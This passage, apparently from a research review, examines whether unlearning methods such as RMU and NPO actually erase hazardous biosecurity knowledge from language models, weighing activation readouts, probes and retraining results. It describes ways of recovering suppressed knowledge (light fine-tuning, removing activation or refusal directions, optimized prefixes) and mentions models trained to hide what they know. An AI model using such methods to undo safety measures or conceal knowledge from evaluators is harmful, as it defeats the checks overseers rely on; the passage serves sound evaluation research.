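The NPO version is harder to judge because it wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, yet removing the direction raised its accuracy to 56.4%. A rise that large over 1,273 questions can't be luck, so its letter choices must have depended on something in the questions or the options. Cues could account for much of that accuracy, since the options alone were enough for 50% to 55% in the test by O'Brien and colleagues. Compared with that range, only the RMU version's 69.5% and, less certainly, the scores just under 58% look too high to come from cues alone.

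GradDiff started at chance on MMLU as well, which points to a general failure to answer four-option questions. Mathematics problems can't have taught it the law and history in MMLU, so training on them more likely repaired its ability to answer such questions. The same repair could have exposed surviving biosecurity knowledge, restored its use of cues, or both.

(The researcher also checked whether refusals were hiding the knowledge. ILU-RMU was the only version with a refusal direction that could be cleanly removed. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 0%, and its biosecurity accuracy didn't recover.)

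### Looking for the answer inside the model

On every test of their answers, Model 2 and Model 3 both appear to lack the knowledge. A stronger test would check for it without relying on the model's answers.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police technique in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and watch for a stronger reaction. The model reads a question with its options, and the evaluator records the activation $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$. Over a set $K$ of questions that the model knows, the average difference between the correct option and the wrong ones gives a direction:

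$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,\text{correct}} - \text{mean of } x_{q,\text{wrong}}\right)$$

For a new question, the option with the largest projection $\langle x_{q,j}, w\rangle$ counts as the one the model recognizes. A question counts as known only if the base model answers it correctly in every cyclic order of the options, which a model that always picks the same letter can't do.

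Before unlearning, this readout found the correct option on 85% of the known questions in gemma-2-9b. After RMU, it did so on only 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. By contrast, the figure stayed between 85% and 93% in models that Dingeto or others had trained to hide what they knew. The readout therefore distinguishes a model that withholds an answer from one that no longer represents it, at least when nobody has trained the model to evade the test.

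RMU moves activations towards one fixed vector, but a shift shared by all four options can't by itself make the readout fail. Adding the same vector $v$ to the activations for all four options adds the same amount, $\langle v, w\rangle$, to each projection and leaves their ranking unchanged. For the readout to fail, the differences between the options must have shrunk or become scrambled.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. The 95% interval around 39% runs from 30% to 49%, and at the upper end over a quarter of the original lead over unknown questions would remain. Dingeto also notes that the clean result comes from a single RMU run. The readout fell just as far in Qwen2.5-7B, from 85% to 36% after RMU and 38% after NPO. It fell less in Zephyr-7B, from 91% to 46% after RMU and 51% after NPO.

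Li and colleagues' linear probes found almost nothing in RMU models, but a different kind of probe recovered substantial biosecurity content from unlearned models. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a new output layer at each depth of unlearned Zephyr-7B models to write answers directly from the activations there. A language model then graded the answers for hazardous content. The probes recovered more of it from RMU than from NPO, even though RMU had the lower multiple-choice score.

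But Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the biosecurity questions before testing it on the rest. An output layer for Zephyr has about 131 million parameters, enough to learn much about what answers on this test look like. Training the same probe on a model that had never learned the material would show how much of the leak comes from the probe.

### Retraining on a handful of examples

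The evidence that unlearning did not remove the knowledge is strongest when light retraining restores the answers. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which had scored 29.9% on the biosecurity questions. Training on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the forbidden material, raised its score to 61.6%. Training on five examples from the forget set instead raised it to 62.4%. The base model scored 64.4%. (Feng and colleagues (2025) quoted the 62.4% as a retain-set result, but the difference is small.) The NPO version recovered less, rising from 29.5% to 52.7% with ten retain-set examples.

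Feng and colleagues object that retraining can raise a model's test score without recovering any knowledge. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. An evaluator who saw that rise in an unlearned model would have wrongly concluded that the model had retained the facts.

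What Phi-1.5 learned is less clear. Feng and colleagues expected no carry-over because the questions concern different people, but there are ten questions per author. If they drew the 500 training questions at random, about 94% of the authors would appear in them at least once, and learning one fact about an author can help a model answer other questions about that author. Phi-1.5 may also have learned the answer format, cues in the options, or a letter that was correct more often in the generated key. Counting how often the model chose each letter before and after training would test the last possibility.

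Models can learn to answer from cues alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained models on answer options with the questions removed, and the models did well on new questions from the same tests. Even DeBERTa, a far smaller and older language model, did well.

The objection is weaker against the RMU result. Ten harmless examples can't contain the answers to the roughly 400 extra questions that the retrained model got right. They might have taught it to use cues, but the filtered models' scores suggest that cues and general biology only get a model to about 40% on this test, well short of 61.6%. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, retraining also raised forget-set scores when the text had little to do with the subject, and even meaningless filler text helped slightly. Filler can't teach facts, so that small gain must come from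 repairing the model. Closely related text helped more, but it is harder to tell whether that gain came from repairing the model or teaching it facts.

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to meet the objection. They split a set of independent facts in two, made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on one part and tested it on the other. In one of the sets they used, the facts were the years of twentieth-century events. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, and answer options that are four plausible years offer few cues.

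For facts learned in original training, the retrained unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of a base model retrained in the same way. Guessing contributes to both scores, so the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower. Retraining worked on the events even after Deeb and Roger had applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set also fell to 25%. A model can therefore score at chance on both the forget and retain sets while still holding the facts.

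They also retrained a model on invented birthdays it had never seen, and its accuracy on other invented birthdays reached at most 31.2%. Retraining therefore added little accuracy when the model had no knowledge to recover. This control doesn't cover their WMDP questions, whose options do contain cues, so the result on historical events is more convincing.

Retraining doesn't always recover unlearned facts, either. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, retraining recovered most of the birthdays after RMU but few after the other two methods. Those two methods may have removed the facts, or hidden them in a way that this retraining didn't undo.

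### Readings that fit both findings

After RMU, the readout recovered almost none of the targeted knowledge, but retraining recovered almost all of it. Both results can be correct, because retraining changes the model's weights, while the readout measures the activations the model computes as it processes a question. If RMU disrupts an early step, the later layers never compute the answer, so the readout can't find it. The weights that would have produced the answer may still be nearly intact, and a little training that removes the disruption lets the model use them again.

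Łucki and colleagues have good evidence for this reading. When they decoded letter choices from the RMU model's intermediate layers, even the best layer reached only 31.8%, which agrees with the readout. When they removed one direction per layer from the model's activations, without changing any weights, accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the base model's. This didn't train the model on any biology, though they used forget-set questions to find the directions.

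Another possibility is that RMU did remove the knowledge and retraining taught the model to do well on the test. This fits the readout, but ten examples would have had to teach far more than anyone has shown they can, and it doesn't explain the 64.7%. It is more plausible that most of the knowledge survived and that some of the regained points come from cues or a repaired answer format.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the two results come from different models. The 39% is from gemma-2-9b and the 61.6% is from Zephyr-7B. Zephyr's readout fell only to 46%, so some of the knowledge may have remained visible in that model.

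Dingeto doesn't dispute that retraining can bring knowledge back, but counts RMU as erasure because no prompt or password recovers the answers. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% with an optimized prefix, which makes even that doubtful. Feng and colleagues calculate that the 100-token prefix could hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to store the correct answers needed for that score. But the search used only six questions, so it had no access to the other answers. Their better evidence is that a prefix tuned on a model that had memorized the test raised an ordinary Llama-3.2-1B from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prefix can evidently raise a score without undoing any unlearning, although this one may have improved how the model took the test rather than what it knew.

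Running the readout on the same RMU model before and after the ten-example retraining would narrow this down, as would giving that retraining to one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. If the filtered model's accuracy stayed near 40%, the RMU model's jump to 61.6% would have to come mostly from knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights.
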